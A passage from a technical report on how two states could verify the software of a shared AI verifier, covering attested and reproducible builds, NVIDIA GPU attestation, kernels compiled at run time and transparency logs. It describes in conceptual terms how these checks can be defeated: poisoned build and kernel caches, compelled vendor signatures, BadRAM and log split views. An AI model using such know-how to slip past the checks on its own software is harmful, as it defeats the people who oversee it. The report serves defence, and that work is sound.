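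The researchers also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. They considered four kinds of attack: altering the source code during the build, altering the build's output, altering the builder image, and passing off a copied repository as the original. Tamarin found an attack of each kind when the researchers left the relevant check out of the model, and none when they included it. The proof assumes that the TEE and the transparency log are trustworthy. It covers the protocol but not the prototype's code, so a flaw in the sandbox could still defeat the system.

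### Provenance signed by a build service

Most signed build records today involve no TEE. A hosted service compiles the code and signs the provenance, a record of the source, tools and service that produced the binary. The industry framework SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades such records. Level 1 of SLSA's *Build* track requires only that a record exist, and anyone can forge it. At level 2 the build service signs the record, which protects the binary after the build, though forgery "may be easy". Level 3 requires the service to isolate builds from one another and to keep its signing secrets away from the build steps. Forging a record should then be "beyond the capabilities of most adversaries", but that claim does not extend to major states.

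According to GitHub's *Artifact attestations*, GitHub's build records reach level 2 by default, and level 3 if the project builds through a shared, vetted set of instructions. Each record names the repository, the commit and the build workflow. GitHub signs the records through Sigstore, an open-source signing project that also enters those from public repositories in a public log.

For each release, Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in confidential virtual machines, commits a configuration file to a public GitHub repository, with hashes of the firmware, the machine image and the model weights. GitHub's service builds the release, computes the measurements the hardware should report, and publishes them as reference values with a Sigstore signature. The configuration file's hash goes into the kernel's start-up options, which the processor measures, so nobody can swap the file unnoticed.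 Before sending any data, the customer's software compares the published measurements with the machine's attestation report.

This means customers rely on GitHub rather than Tinfoil for the reference value. Tinfoil's *Publish, Audit, Attest* (2025) lists what customers still have to trust: the chip makers, GitHub, Sigstore, and the Go compiler and its dependencies. Reproducible builds were a goal at the time. Tinfoil's current documentation describes the machine image as byte-for-byte reproducible, which would let customers check GitHub's build of it. That claim doesn't cover the inference engine, which comes in a separate container.

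An attack in May 2026 showed that malicious packages can carry valid signed build records. According to SLSA (2026), attackers got their code into a cache that was loaded by the release process for TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries. The code read an identity token from the build process's memory, and the attackers used the token to publish 84 malicious packages. Each package had valid provenance naming the correct repository and workflow.

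An attested build has no such token to steal, because the signing key stays inside the processor. The poisoned cache could still have corrupted the output unless the builder checked cached files against hashes fixed in the source, as Kettle does.

### Whom Y has to trust

| Method | Y must trust | Must the build be deterministic? | Must Y have the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | Itself, or at least one honest rebuilder | Yes | Only to rebuild it itself |
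| Attested build | The TEE's maker and the builder image | No | No |
| Signed provenance | The build service | No | No |

Suppose the chip maker and the build service are both companies in state X. Signed provenance then fails because X can order the service to sign a false record, without any technical attack. A reproducible build is the hardest for X to subvert, because state Y compiles the code on its own computers and X cannot influence the result unless it has planted a backdoor in them.

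The attested build is harder to judge, because its effect on Y depends on who made the chips. X could make the chip maker certify a key that X holds, then use that key to sign false build statements that Y could not tell from real ones. However, Y already relies on a chip maker to believe the report from the machine running the AI verifier. If the same company made the chips in that machine and the build machine, the attested build adds no new party to trust. A company willing to forge the build statement could also forge the run-time report, and reproducible builds would not prevent that. If different companies made the two chips, the attested build leaves Y worse off, because either company could deceive it.

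X might also attack the build machine without the chip maker's help. Arko and Asad exclude invasive physical attacks by whoever hosts the machine, but a state hosting it could carry them out. In the BadRAM attack of 2025, researchers tampered with the small chip from which a computer reads the properties of its memory module. An AMD machine could then present the measurement of one image while running another. AMD fixed this with a firmware update. Hugenroth and colleagues point out that attestation reports include the firmware version, so users can reject builds made on the older firmware and repeat them. But this helps only after somebody has published the flaw, and a state that discovers one has good reason to keep it secret.

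X can falsify a build only by interfering while it runs, and a build takes an hour or two. Inspectors from both states could watch one machine for that long, whereas the AI verifier's machine might need guarding for years.

Attested builds are most useful when a vendor will not release its source code. Inspectors from X and Y could read the code on the vendor's premises and note its hash, and an attested build would link that hash to a measurement. *Attestable Audit* (2026) uses this arrangement for proprietary software. The builder publishes the hashes of the source and the build configuration together with the measurement of the result, while the code and the binary stay private. With Kettle, the vendor can also check the builder's measurement before sending the source over an encrypted channel, so the machine's host never sees the source.

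Cryptography might eventually replace the chip maker in this role. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) aims for proofs that a particular compiler turned a particular source into a particular binary, which others could check without repeating the compilation. Hugenroth and colleagues describe the cryptography behind zero-knowledge proofs in general as heavy and slow, so this is not yet an obvious choice for a program as large as an inference engine.

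### Chips from rival makers

X and Y could run the same reproducible build in TEEs from several makers, such as one that X trusts and one that Y trusts. If the signed statements all give the same hash, the binary is correct as long as at least one maker is honest, and the states need not agree on which one. Hugenroth and colleagues call this an "anytrust" setup. With three makers, it protects the user even if the TEEs from two of them have backdoors.

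The scheme depends on the build being deterministic. Otherwise two uncompromised TEEs produce different binaries, and each binary is only as trustworthy as the maker of the chip that built it. X and Y could then run both binaries on the same records and accept "compliant" only if both return it. This would protect Y against a rigged verdict, but either binary could leak X's secrets.

For two states that hold the source and can already rebuild it themselves, the anytrust setup mainly helps by stopping either state from blocking the AI verifier with a false report of a mismatch. If both states agree to rebuild inside TEEs, a state reporting a mismatch must produce a signed statement showing it, which it cannot fake without breaking its own TEE or corrupting the TEE's maker. Smaller parties to the agreement that cannot rebuild the software could rely on the same statements.

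The two methods can also be combined in layers. Dstack, a framework for running applications in TEEs, has a reproducible operating system, and its developers compile other components inside a TEE running that system. Their *Verifying TEE Applications* calls reproducible builds the "gold standard" but says they are often too complex in practice. X and Y could likewise make as many components reproducible as they can, starting with the builder, and keep attested builds for the rest.

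### Accurate records of malicious code

All three methods establish only which source a binary came from. As Arko and Asad write, "Attestation proves identity, not intent." If the source contains a backdoor, the build copies it into the binary, and the record correctly names the commit that introduced it.

In June 2026, attackers took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and added malicious commits outside the reviewed history of several repositories, according to Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks. They then started the official build process, which published at least 32 infected packages with valid provenance. Unlike in the TanStack attack, nobody had to steal a token from a running build, because the official pipeline itself built the infected packages.

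A customer who checked only that the repository and build process were right would have accepted them. X and Y would reject them if they accept only the exact commit that both have reviewed.

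## How much of an AI inference stack can be rebuilt from source

A rebuild, an attested build and a signed build record all connect a binary to source code, which helps only if somebody can read that source. For an AI verifier running on NVIDIA GPUs, X and Y can compile the operating system and the inference engine themselves, but NVIDIA supplies the GPU's firmware and the main CUDA libraries only as binaries.

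Most software built for TEEs is hard to reproduce even when its source is public. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 TEE deployments from a public list and from the cloud marketplaces of Microsoft and Google. Only 27 had both public source code and a published reference value to compare a rebuild with. The researchers tried to rebuild those 27. Seven matched when the researchers followed the public instructions, three more matched after the developers supplied missing details, and 17 never matched. Counting the 88 that lacked source code, a reference value or both, 91% of the deployments were not reproducible.

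Most of the sample ran on SGX, an older Intel TEE that isolates a single program, and only three deployments ran on TDX. The figure is therefore at best a rough guide to GPU inference. The build tool seemed to matter more than the TEE. Among the non-academic projects, three of the seven that used Bazel, Nix or Yocto, which can fix every dependency in advance, were reproducible, compared with only three of the 57 that had no identifiable build system.

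The causes of the mismatches were often mundane. A build of Microsoft's CCF, a framework for shared ledgers, matched the official release only after the developers disclosed the directory where they had compiled it. The documentation for Gramine, which runs Linux programs inside SGX, named Ubuntu 22.04, but the official release came from a Debian 11 system with particular compiler settings. SGX versions of the MongoDB database and the Nginx web server generated a new certificate during every build and included it in the measured files, so no two builds could match. Of the 12 SGX developers Wilde and colleagues interviewed, five called reproducibility essential to security, but only one treated it as a priority.

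X and Y could avoid most of these problems by compiling their own copies. A customer who checks a vendor's release has to recreate the vendor's build environment, down to the name of a directory, but X and Y would only have to match each other's builds, so they could choose the directory, compiler and settings themselves. This approach works for every layer that has public source and that the hardware will load without its manufacturer's signature.

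### The layers from the processor up

The table lists the stack for a TDX guest with an NVIDIA GPU, from the bottom up. The GPU System Processor (GSP) is a small processor that manages the rest of the GPU. cuBLAS and cuDNN are NVIDIA's libraries for matrix arithmetic and neural networks, and NCCL moves data between GPUs. PyTorch is the machine-learning framework that vLLM is built on. "None known" means that nobody seems to have published a successful rebuild.

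| Layer | Public source? | Bit-identical rebuild? | Who must sign it? | What measures it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU microcode | No | Impossible for outsiders | Intel | The processor, which reports a version number |
| TDX module | Yes | Intel gives instructions; no independent result known | Intel | The processor, when it loads the module |
| Virtual firmware | Yes | Yes, for one TDX guest | Nobody | The TDX module, in MRTD |
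| Linux kernel and system files | Yes | Yes for one SEV-SNP guest, only partly for its TDX version | Nobody | Firmware and bootloader, in the run-time registers |
| NVIDIA's open kernel modules | Yes | None known | Nobody | Guest software, in the run-time registers |
| GPU firmware, including the GSP's | No | Impossible for outsiders | NVIDIA | The GPU |
| CUDA user-mode driver and runtime | No | Impossible for outsiders | Nobody | Guest software |
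| cuBLAS and cuDNN | No, apart from some interface code | Impossible for outsiders | Nobody | Guest software |
| NCCL | Yes | None known | Nobody | Guest software |
| PyTorch | Yes | None known with CUDA | Nobody | Guest software |
| vLLM | Yes | None known with CUDA | Nobody | Guest software |
| GPU kernels compiled at run time | Depends on the kernel | Depends on the compiler | Nobody | Nothing, unless the engine records them |

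The signatures column covers only signature checks that the hardware enforces. Publishers often sign their downloads too, but processors and GPUs don't check those signatures. In a guest that uses Linux's module-signing rules, X and Y could sign the kernel modules with a key they control jointly.

Google reviewed the TDX module and its loader before TDX went on sale, and Intel then published the source code of both. According to Google (2023), the published code leaves out low-level parts such as microcode, which is the lowest-level software in a processor. Y can require a recent microcode version, but it cannot recompute the microcode's hash without the source.

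According to the repository for Intel's *tdx-module*, Intel publishes the source so that people can review it and reproduce the official binary. Intel offers similar build instructions for the loader. Because the processor runs only a module that Intel has signed, X and Y can't substitute their own build. They have to follow Intel's instructions, which may change between releases, and compare the result with Intel's binary, ignoring the signature. If the two match, the published source is the right thing to review for this layer.

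X and Y can run any guest firmware and operating system they compile. The most informative public test is Wilde and colleagues' attempt to rebuild Secret VM, a confidential virtual machine from the blockchain project Secret Network. On AMD's SEV-SNP, which reports a single measurement, the rebuild matched. On TDX, the launch measurement and one of the four run-time registers matched, but the other three did not. The researchers doubted that their measuring tool was at fault because they had run the same command on the released copy and their own. They had not heard from the developers when they wrote the paper, so the cause is unknown.

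*Dstack* (2025) also lists its guest operating system as reproducible. A determined team can therefore make a whole operating system reproducible, but neither project has publicly passed the stricter test of matching all five TDX registers.

NVIDIA's Linux kernel modules come in an open and a closed version. According to NVIDIA's driver documentation, confidential computing works only with the open modules. The installer contains these already compiled, but a user can leave out the compiled copies and build the modules from source. X and Y should do that, because their builds would then not have to match NVIDIA's.

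According to an older NVIDIA guide, for driver 530.41.03, the company produces the published source by "various processing" of code it shares with its closed drivers. This would worry someone trying to show that NVIDIA's own binary came from the published files, but it makes no difference to X and Y if they compile those files and run the result. NVIDIA also allows any reasonably modern version of two common compilers, so X and Y would have to agree on an exact version.

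NVIDIA's open kernel modules depend on closed GSP firmware below them and closed CUDA libraries above them, and NVIDIA requires all three to come from the same release. The libraries are the same whether a customer chooses the open or the proprietary kernel modules. If X and Y need to move to a new release to fix a flaw in any of these components, they must replace all three and again review the parts they can read.

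The hardware would allow states X and Y to run their own builds of the CUDA user-mode driver and cuBLAS, but they have no source to build them from. A signature requirement is less of an obstacle. The TDX module needs Intel's signature, but the states can still check the module against its source, which they can't do for cuBLAS.

NCCL, PyTorch and vLLM have public source, and bit-identical rebuilds may be possible even though none have been published. The common causes of variation between builds have known fixes. For example, the manual for nvcc, NVIDIA's compiler for GPU code, lists a `--frandom-seed` option. In GCC, the option of that name fixes the random names that the compiler would otherwise generate during a build.

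However, NVIDIA doesn't publish nvcc's source either. X and Y could read the code they compile but not the compiler's own source, and the compiler could add a backdoor of the kind Thompson described, which Wheeler's test could not rule out. Public source therefore gives X and Y less assurance about NCCL, PyTorch and vLLM than about Linux, which they could compile starting from a tiny seed program.

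### How an NVIDIA GPU attests its firmware

The processor's attestation report does not describe the GPU, which has its own memory, firmware and signing key. Outsiders have had to piece together how the GPU's attestation works, because NVIDIA documents it only in outline. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a paper at the 2026 MLSys conference, did this for the H100 by adding monitoring code to the open kernel modules, intercepting calls to the closed libraries, and reading NVIDIA's patents. In simplified form, the procedure is as follows:

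1. During manufacture, NVIDIA puts a unique secret key into each GPU and issues a certificate for its public half.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. The GSP's firmware arrives from the guest, because NVIDIA ships it with the driver.
3. The GPU combines its built-in secret with hashes of certain firmware to produce an attestation key. Different firmware would therefore produce a different key. The built-in key signs a certificate for the attestation key.
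4. A program in the guest collects a chain of five certificates that ends at NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, so that a corrupted driver can't supply a false one, and asks an NVIDIA server whether any certificate has been revoked.
5. The GPU returns a report signed with the attestation key. The report has 64 measurement records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware.
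6. The program downloads NVIDIA's reference files for those versions, checks NVIDIA's signatures on them, and compares the records with the permitted values. If everything matches, the user can let the GPU accept work.

In the terms of Birkholz and colleagues, NVIDIA is both the endorser and the reference value provider. It also wrote the firmware and runs the service that reports which certificates are still valid. If a state compelled NVIDIA to sign an altered firmware image, NVIDIA could publish matching reference files, and all 64 records would match. Elsewhere, the remedy for a corrupt vendor was to compute reference values independently from source, but X and Y have no source for this firmware.

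A GPU could also pass the comparison while running an old release with a well-known flaw. The program chooses the reference files according to the versions named in the GPU's report, so a match shows only that the GPU runs genuine copies of those versions. X and Y would have to list the permitted versions in their agreement and reject all others, even those for which NVIDIA still supplies valid reference files.

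Another problem is that the GPU's firmware produces the report about itself. Gu and colleagues infer from NVIDIA's patents that a security processor called SEC2 generates the report, but according to a 2023 talk at NVIDIA's GTC conference, a different processor does. In both accounts, NVIDIA's closed-source code collects the hashes and gets them signed.

The attestation key offers some protection, because the GPU would derive a different key from different firmware. But if an attacker exploits a flaw in the NVIDIA-signed firmware to take control of it after the GPU has started, the firmware has already produced the right key, and the attacker could presumably make it report the expected hashes from then on. Intel's design has a similar weak point in the microcode, but outsiders can at least read the TDX module.

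A verifier can't rely on the GPU's attestation report to check the software that runs on the CPU. The GPU can't read the guest's private memory, so it can't hash the kernel modules, the CUDA libraries or vLLM. Evidence about those files has to come from the guest's own measurement registers. The GPU's report does include a driver version, but this is a label and doesn't verify the driver's code.

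### The path that outsiders could not check

After attestation, the guest and the GPU exchange data through buffers that the host can read and alter. X's administrators control the host, so the data needs encryption and protection against tampering. Gu and colleagues found six kinds of traffic and assessed five of them, largely by studying and modifying the open kernel modules.

All five paths had at least a minor weakness. When the driver sends a command to the GSP, it encrypts the contents but leaves most of the bookkeeping data readable. The researchers concluded that a hostile host could alter some of that data to repeat, drop or reorder commands. Two other paths used unprotected completion signals. The remaining two leaked small amounts of information, such as the rough size of a transfer. The team reported the weaknesses to NVIDIA before publication.

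They could not assess the path CUDA itself uses, and their results table gives it a question mark for both confidentiality and integrity. They could see the CUDA user-mode driver ask for two sets of encryption keys, but it used them inside closed code, so they offered only what they called "reasoned speculation" about how the protection ought to work.

This path carries the model's weights, the user's data, the GPU kernels and their arguments, and the queues of work. If part of it is unprotected, an attacker might be able to change what the GPU computes even after every measurement has matched. Nobody has shown such a flaw, but researchers found weaknesses in every path they could examine, so it would be odd to assume that this one has none.

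Closed documentation caused a similar problem with the GPU's control registers, the addresses through which a host normally reads and changes a GPU's settings. Confidential mode is supposed to hide most of them. The team read the whole address range and found that 99.78% of it returned zero, but 1,042 locations still gave the host a value. Most of these registers have no public description of what they do, so the researchers couldn't tell whether any was dangerous.

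### Rebuilding from source and reassembling binaries

Closed components don't prevent a disk image from being reproducible. Suppose the recipe for the AI verifier's image says to compile Linux and vLLM from named commits, download a particular NVIDIA driver package, check the package's SHA-256 hash, and pack everything in alphabetical order with a fixed date. X and Y follow the recipe separately and get the same image. Its digest is

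d = H(pack(compile(S₁), compile(S₂), B)),

where S₁ and S₂ are the source code of Linux and vLLM, and B is NVIDIA's package.

The image meets the usual definition of a reproducible build, because the publisher decides what counts as an input. However, X and Y have rebuilt only the parts that come from S₁ and S₂, and have copied B. If B contains a hidden function, both images contain it and the digests still agree. An image made entirely of downloaded binaries could be reproducible even if nobody rebuilding it compiled any code.

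Reassembling fixed binaries is still worth doing. If each state downloads its own copy of B, matching digests show that neither has substituted an altered one. That leaves NVIDIA as the only party that could have put something harmful in B. The states can also test and disassemble the package knowing that the AI verifier will run the same bytes, and their findings stay valid as long as the package doesn't change. But they can't read its source code. Anyone who calls an inference image reproducible should therefore say which parts are built from source and list the binaries that aren't.

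*OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open system for private AI inference on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100, and compares it with six other designs on seven properties, including reproducible builds. Google's and Anthropic's designs get no credit for reproducible builds because neither company publishes binaries or source. Apple's design gets partial credit because Apple publishes its system images but only some of the source and build process. Three academic prototypes and OpenPcc itself get full credit.

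The marks are not very reliable. The paper treats the academic prototypes as reproducible "by construction" because their source is open, but in the survey by Wilde and colleagues, none of the 31 academic projects was reproducible and only one had published a reference value. Google also gets full marks for separating the company that runs the service from the one that vouches for the hardware, although according to the paper's text, Google does both.

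*OpenPcc* says that its entire image is "reproducible from public source", but its section on future work contradicts this. The prototype boots from a Debian image that "stops short" of the required reproducibility, and the paper describes a single build of the whole virtual machine, with matching TDX measurements, as still unsolved at production scale. A generous reading is that the full marks in the paper's comparison describe the finished design, since the paper says the comparison shows what OpenPcc "targets".

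Even the finished design could not accurately be described as built "from public source". The prototype uses NVIDIA driver 595.71.05 and CUDA 13.2. A future version could compile Debian, the open kernel modules and vLLM, but it would have to copy the closed CUDA libraries from NVIDIA's packages. This mix of compiled and copied parts is probably the best anyone can do at present with an NVIDIA GPU.

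### What the OpenPcc client checks

A reproducible image protects a user only if the user's software compares the right measurements. *OpenPcc* lists the checks that its client makes before sending a prompt, but this list differs from the account in its security analysis of which components the measurements cover.

| Component | Check listed for the client | Claim in the security analysis |
|---|---|---|
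| Processor and TDX module | Status is "OK", "OutOfDate" or "SWHardeningNeeded"; debugging is off | The hardware protects the guest |
| Virtual firmware | MRTD equals the expected firmware digest | Covered |
| Linux kernel | None listed | Covered |
| vLLM and other application code | None listed | Covered |
| GPU firmware | The comparison with reference values succeeded; secure boot is on and debugging is off | Covered |

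In a TDX guest, the run-time registers normally record the kernel and application, but the list of checks doesn't include those registers. If the list is complete, a dishonest operator could keep the approved firmware and start a different kernel, or a copy of vLLM that saves every prompt, and the client wouldn't detect the change. The client would be safe if the approved firmware could start only the approved kernel and that kernel could run only the approved application. The software may also check more than the paper lists.

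Accepting the status "OutOfDate" is also a concern, because it means that the platform is missing security updates and may have vulnerabilities that Intel has already fixed and publicly described. A commercial service might accept this status for a few days to avoid shutting down while it installs an update, but if Y accepted it, X would have a reason never to update.

The client also relies on Intel's attestation service to appraise the reports from the processor and the GPU and sign a token with the results, which is the passport model described earlier. NVIDIA's reference design for confidential containers likewise relies on an NVIDIA service to appraise the GPU. Y would do better to obtain the original reports, run its own appraiser, and compare all five TDX registers with values it has computed itself.

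### Code that appears after the measurement

The AI verifier may run machine code that did not exist when the guest recorded the register values, even if X and Y have agreed on a value for every register and the verifier's machine reports them all correctly. Inference engines often compile GPU kernels while they run, because the fastest kernel for a calculation depends on the GPU model and the sizes of the matrices.

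Triton, a widely used tool, compiles GPU kernels written in a form of Python the first time a program calls them. PyTorch's `torch.compile` records the operations that a model's Python code performs, combines several of them, and generates new kernels, often in Triton. *Numbat* (2026) explains that this reduces the overhead of sending each operation through the Python interpreter but makes the system more complex. Many programs also include kernels in PTX, an intermediate language, which the CUDA driver compiles into machine code when the program loads them, as NVIDIA describes.

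With autotuning, the engine compiles several versions of a kernel, times them on the GPU and keeps the fastest. Small timing differences can change which version is kept, so two untampered runs of the same image may end up with different machine code. Even a fixed binary can produce different results from run to run, because it can add numbers in a different order each time and round them differently. NVIDIA lets programmers avoid this for some operations.

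A list of the files in an image doesn't show which of them will run, because Python looks for a module only when a program imports it. Python searches a list of directories and loads the first match. The program can build the module's name from a configuration file, and some model formats contain Python code that runs when the model loads.

None of this has to defeat attestation. If K is a kernel compiled at run time, then

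K = C(s, o),

where C is the compiler, s is the kernel's source and o stands for the options and any other inputs. If compilation is deterministic and the measured image fixes C, s and o, the image's digest also determines K, although nobody has hashed K. A reviewer who has read s and trusts C knows what K does. Autotuning weakens this only slightly. X controls the host and could try to slow down one version so that another wins, but it can choose only among versions that the measured code generates.

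The danger comes from inputs outside the image. NVIDIA's reference design warns that environment variables and configuration supplied from outside the guest can be manipulated unless they arrive as sealed secrets. It gives a similar warning about attached storage. Both warnings matter here because engines usually cache compiled kernels to avoid recompiling them after a restart, and an environment variable can set the cache's location.

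X could exploit this by pointing the cache at a disk it controls and filling it with its own kernels. The engine would find what looked like a compiled copy of an approved kernel and run it. All the TDX registers would match, and so would the GPU's 64 records, which describe firmware and configuration rather than the kernels the GPU runs later. The attack resembles the poisoned build cache at TanStack, except that it happens on the machine running the AI verifier.

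### Compiling early or measuring later

X and Y could compile every kernel before they measure the image. They would choose one GPU model, fix the input sizes, run autotuning once and save the versions it selects. They would have to compile the kernels to the GPU's machine code, because the driver would still compile PTX at run time. The image would then need no GPU compiler or writable cache, and its digest would cover the kernels like any other files.

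The drawback is less flexibility and probably less speed. Each GPU model needs its own set of kernels, and an input of unexpected size has to use a slower general-purpose kernel or wait for a new build. This would be a nuisance for a commercial service that changes models every few weeks. X and Y could accept it more easily, since under a freeze they would keep the same model, engine and hardware anyway.

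This approach also fits the strictest published advice on protecting model weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) summarises a RAND report on defending weights against the most capable attackers, including major states. One condition is that the code inside the TEE be "prespecified, audited, and signed". If an engine generates some of its code after starting up, that code is not literally prespecified.

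The alternative is to keep the compiler in the image and measure what it produces. The engine would hash each new kernel and add the digest to a run-time register before sending the kernel to the GPU. Y would compile the same sources on its own machine and compare the digests. This preserves the engine's flexibility, but it requires changes to the engine and a deterministic compiler, and the reviewers have to trust the compiler as well as the kernels.

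The register's final value depends on the order in which the inference engine adds kernels. In the toy example from the beginning, the register held 84 after the engine had loaded. If the engine then adds kernels with digests 11 and 25, the register changes to 69 and then to 38. If it adds them in the opposite order, the register changes to 83 and then to 66. An engine that compiles several kernels at once will finish them in an unpredictable order, so Y can't compare the final value with a single reference value and needs the log of individual measurements.

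Y also needs a report made after the engine has compiled its kernels, because a report made at start-up would not include those compiled for its first training record. The engine could run some sample inputs, stop compiling, and then request a signed report from the hardware. If it had to compile another kernel later, it should withhold its verdict until Y had seen a new report.

For Python, X and Y can put every module in a read-only file system and include a hash of the whole file system in the measurement. Which module Python loads then matters less, because reviewers have checked them all. X and Y would also have to fix the search path, block downloads, and store the weights in a format that can't contain code. Reviewers may have to check thousands of files that the AI verifier never uses. *Numbat* goes further and replaces PyTorch with a framework whose applications are single self-contained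 programs, though they still use NVIDIA's closed driver when they run through CUDA.

Whichever approach states X and Y choose, they need NVIDIA's closed compiler tools to produce the GPU's final machine code. Compiling early lets them run those tools once, on a machine they both control, and have specialists disassemble a fixed set of kernels before the AI verifier uses them.

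## Transparency logs for binaries

Most users of an AI service will never rebuild its software, and nobody outside the vendor can rebuild the closed parts. A transparency log, which is an append-only public record, can still help users find out whether the vendor gives them the same version as everyone else. The vendor enters the hash of each release in the log, and the user's software refuses to send data to a machine whose measurements are not there. A vendor who wants to spy on one customer with a doctored version must then publish that version's hash in the log, where others can see it.

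### How a Merkle tree fixes the contents of a log

Most transparency logs use a Merkle tree, because a vendor could edit a simple list of hashes on its website at any time. The log operator hashes each entry, hashes neighbouring results together in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the root, remains. The operator then signs the root, the number of entries and the time. This signed tree head commits the operator to every entry and to the order of the entries.

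The toy hash from the beginning can illustrate this for a log of four releases. It puts two numbers side by side and keeps the remainder after division by 97.

| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| Releases | 41, 17, 52, 60 |
| Pairs | 41 and 17 give 43; 52 and 60 give 22 |
| Root | 43 and 22 give 54 |

Suppose Y wants to check that release 52 is in the log. The operator sends Y the numbers 60 and 43. Y combines 52 with 60 to get 22, combines 43 with 22 to get 54, and compares 54 with the signed root. The numbers 60 and 43 are an inclusion proof, which lets Y check the release without seeing the rest of the log.

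An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree below the root. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries has 20 such levels, so the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The full list of entry hashes would take about 34 million bytes. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof.

Y also needs to know that the operator has not rewritten old entries. Suppose the log gains releases 11 and 25, which together give 58. Combining 54 with 58 gives the new root, 26. Y kept the old root, 54, so the operator only has to send 58 as a consistency proof. Y computes 26 and knows that the new tree contains the old one unchanged. Some tree sizes require more hashes, but never more than 21 for a log that has grown to 1,048,576 entries.

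If the operator had meanwhile changed release 52 to 53, the first four releases would give 57 and the new root would be 35. To satisfy Y, the operator would need a number that gives 35 when combined with 54. With the toy hash, 67 would work, but nobody knows a feasible way to find such a value for a real hash function.

### Split views and witnesses

An operator can defeat both proofs by keeping two trees. Auditors see releases 41, 17, 52 and 60, with root 54. Y sees 41, 17, 52 and a backdoored release, 73, with root 67. Y's inclusion proof for 73 is valid, and later consistency proofs will be too, as long as the operator extends the trees separately and always shows each reader the same one. The auditors never learn that 73 exists. This attack is called a split view.

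Two signed tree heads with the same number of entries but different roots prove that the operator cheated, but somebody has to compare them. Independent parties called witnesses do this routinely. Each witness remembers the last tree head it accepted. When the operator presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and adds its own signature only if the proof is valid. Users accept a tree head only if at least k of the n witnesses have signed it.

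An honest witness signs only one of two conflicting trees, but the operator could show one tree to some honest witnesses and the other tree to the rest. Suppose f witnesses are corrupt and will sign both. The operator needs 2k signatures in all. The corrupt witnesses supply at most 2f and the honest ones n − f, so a split view requires

2k ≤ n + f, or f ≥ 2k − n.

If a log has five witnesses and requires signatures from three, the operator needs only one corrupt witness to get two conflicting versions of the log signed. Requiring four signatures raises that number to three, but it also lets any two witnesses block the log by refusing to sign, where it would otherwise take three.

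### What a log guarantees

If a user's software requires a valid inclusion proof, and too few witnesses are corrupt to create a split view, then every version the software accepts appears in the same log that everyone else reads. Someone monitoring the log can therefore detect a secret or targeted version if they can recognise that its entry doesn't belong there. A vendor can spot a release it never made, such as one signed with its stolen key. An outsider may notice an unexpected release but needs the binary to learn anything more about it.

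A log entry is only a hash, which does not show whether the program contains a backdoor. Logging therefore does not prevent a bad release or show that a binary matches its source.

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a way that a tampered binary could have been logged as a legitimate release. Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp messages in confidential virtual machines, and Meta enters the hashes of its releases in an outside log. When the auditors first examined the system, Meta's staff compiled the bootloader by hand and fetched it from internal storage. One engineer could have slipped into a legitimate update a bootloader that checked only 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash before loading the next files. The altered measurement would have gone into the log with everyone's approval.

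The engineer could later have made a malicious start-up file whose hash matched in those 4 bytes. That takes about 4.3 billion attempts, which a computer can easily make. The machine would still have reported the logged measurement. Trail of Bits thought malicious code introduced this way was "highly unlikely to ever be discovered", even by Meta's own security engineers.

### From web certificates to code transparency

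Transparency logs began with web certificates. A browser accepts a website's encryption key because a certificate authority has vouched for it, but a careless or hacked authority may vouch for an impostor's key. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities enter their certificates in public logs, and website owners watch for certificates they never requested. The logs have recorded more than 10 billion certificates, and browser makers have stopped trusting authorities that broke the rules.

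*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* names two descendants of this system. Key transparency applies it to the public keys of a messaging service's users, so that the provider cannot secretly substitute a key. Cloudflare, an internet-infrastructure company, audits WhatsApp's key transparency log. Binary transparency applies the system to software, which is harder to monitor because a backdoored release may look exactly like a good one, whereas a website owner can easily tell which certificates are false.

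Code transparency services try to supply some of the missing evidence. Developers, build services and reviewers each sign statements, for example that a certain commit produced a certain binary. The service checks each statement against a published policy, adds it to the log and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof that the vendor can ship with the software. A policy might require a reproducible or attested build, or a copy of the binary stored outside the vendor's control, in which case the log holds more than hashes.

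The Internet Engineering Task Force's working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) is writing common formats for these statements and receipts. A SCITT service checks who signed a statement but generally doesn't interpret the contents. A receipt therefore proves that a build service claimed to have compiled a binary from some source, and users still have to decide whether to believe the build service.

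A release with a known security hole stays in an append-only log permanently, and its inclusion proof remains valid, so an operator could run that release again and pass every check. To prevent this, receipts can expire, or the service can issue new ones confirming that no later release has replaced the entry. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's software did not check the age of its proofs, and Meta has since fixed this.

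### What AI services publish

The table compares three large services with Tinfoil, the smaller company described earlier. The entries for Google describe its service at launch in November 2025.

| Service | Hashes in a log | Binaries | Source code | Build instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Yes, for all code | Public, within 90 days of logging | Selected components | Not for the whole system |
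| Meta Private Processing | Yes, in a log that Cloudflare keeps | For "eligible researchers" | Not public when Trail of Bits examined it | Not public when Trail of Bits examined it |
| Google Private AI Compute | Yes, for application binaries | For auditors | For auditors | Not public |
| Tinfoil | Yes, in Sigstore's public log | Public for the machine image | Public for its own components | Public for the machine image |

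According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, an iPhone encrypts a request only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in Apple's transparency log. Servers with Apple's own chips cannot compile or load new code while they run, so they avoid the problem of GPU kernels that appear after the measurement.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders check that the log is consistent, download each release and boot it in a virtual machine. Apple also offers up to $100,000 to anyone who finds a way to run unattested code. It has released the source code for four projects, including the one that creates and checks attestations, under a restrictive licence, but researchers have to study the binaries for everything else.

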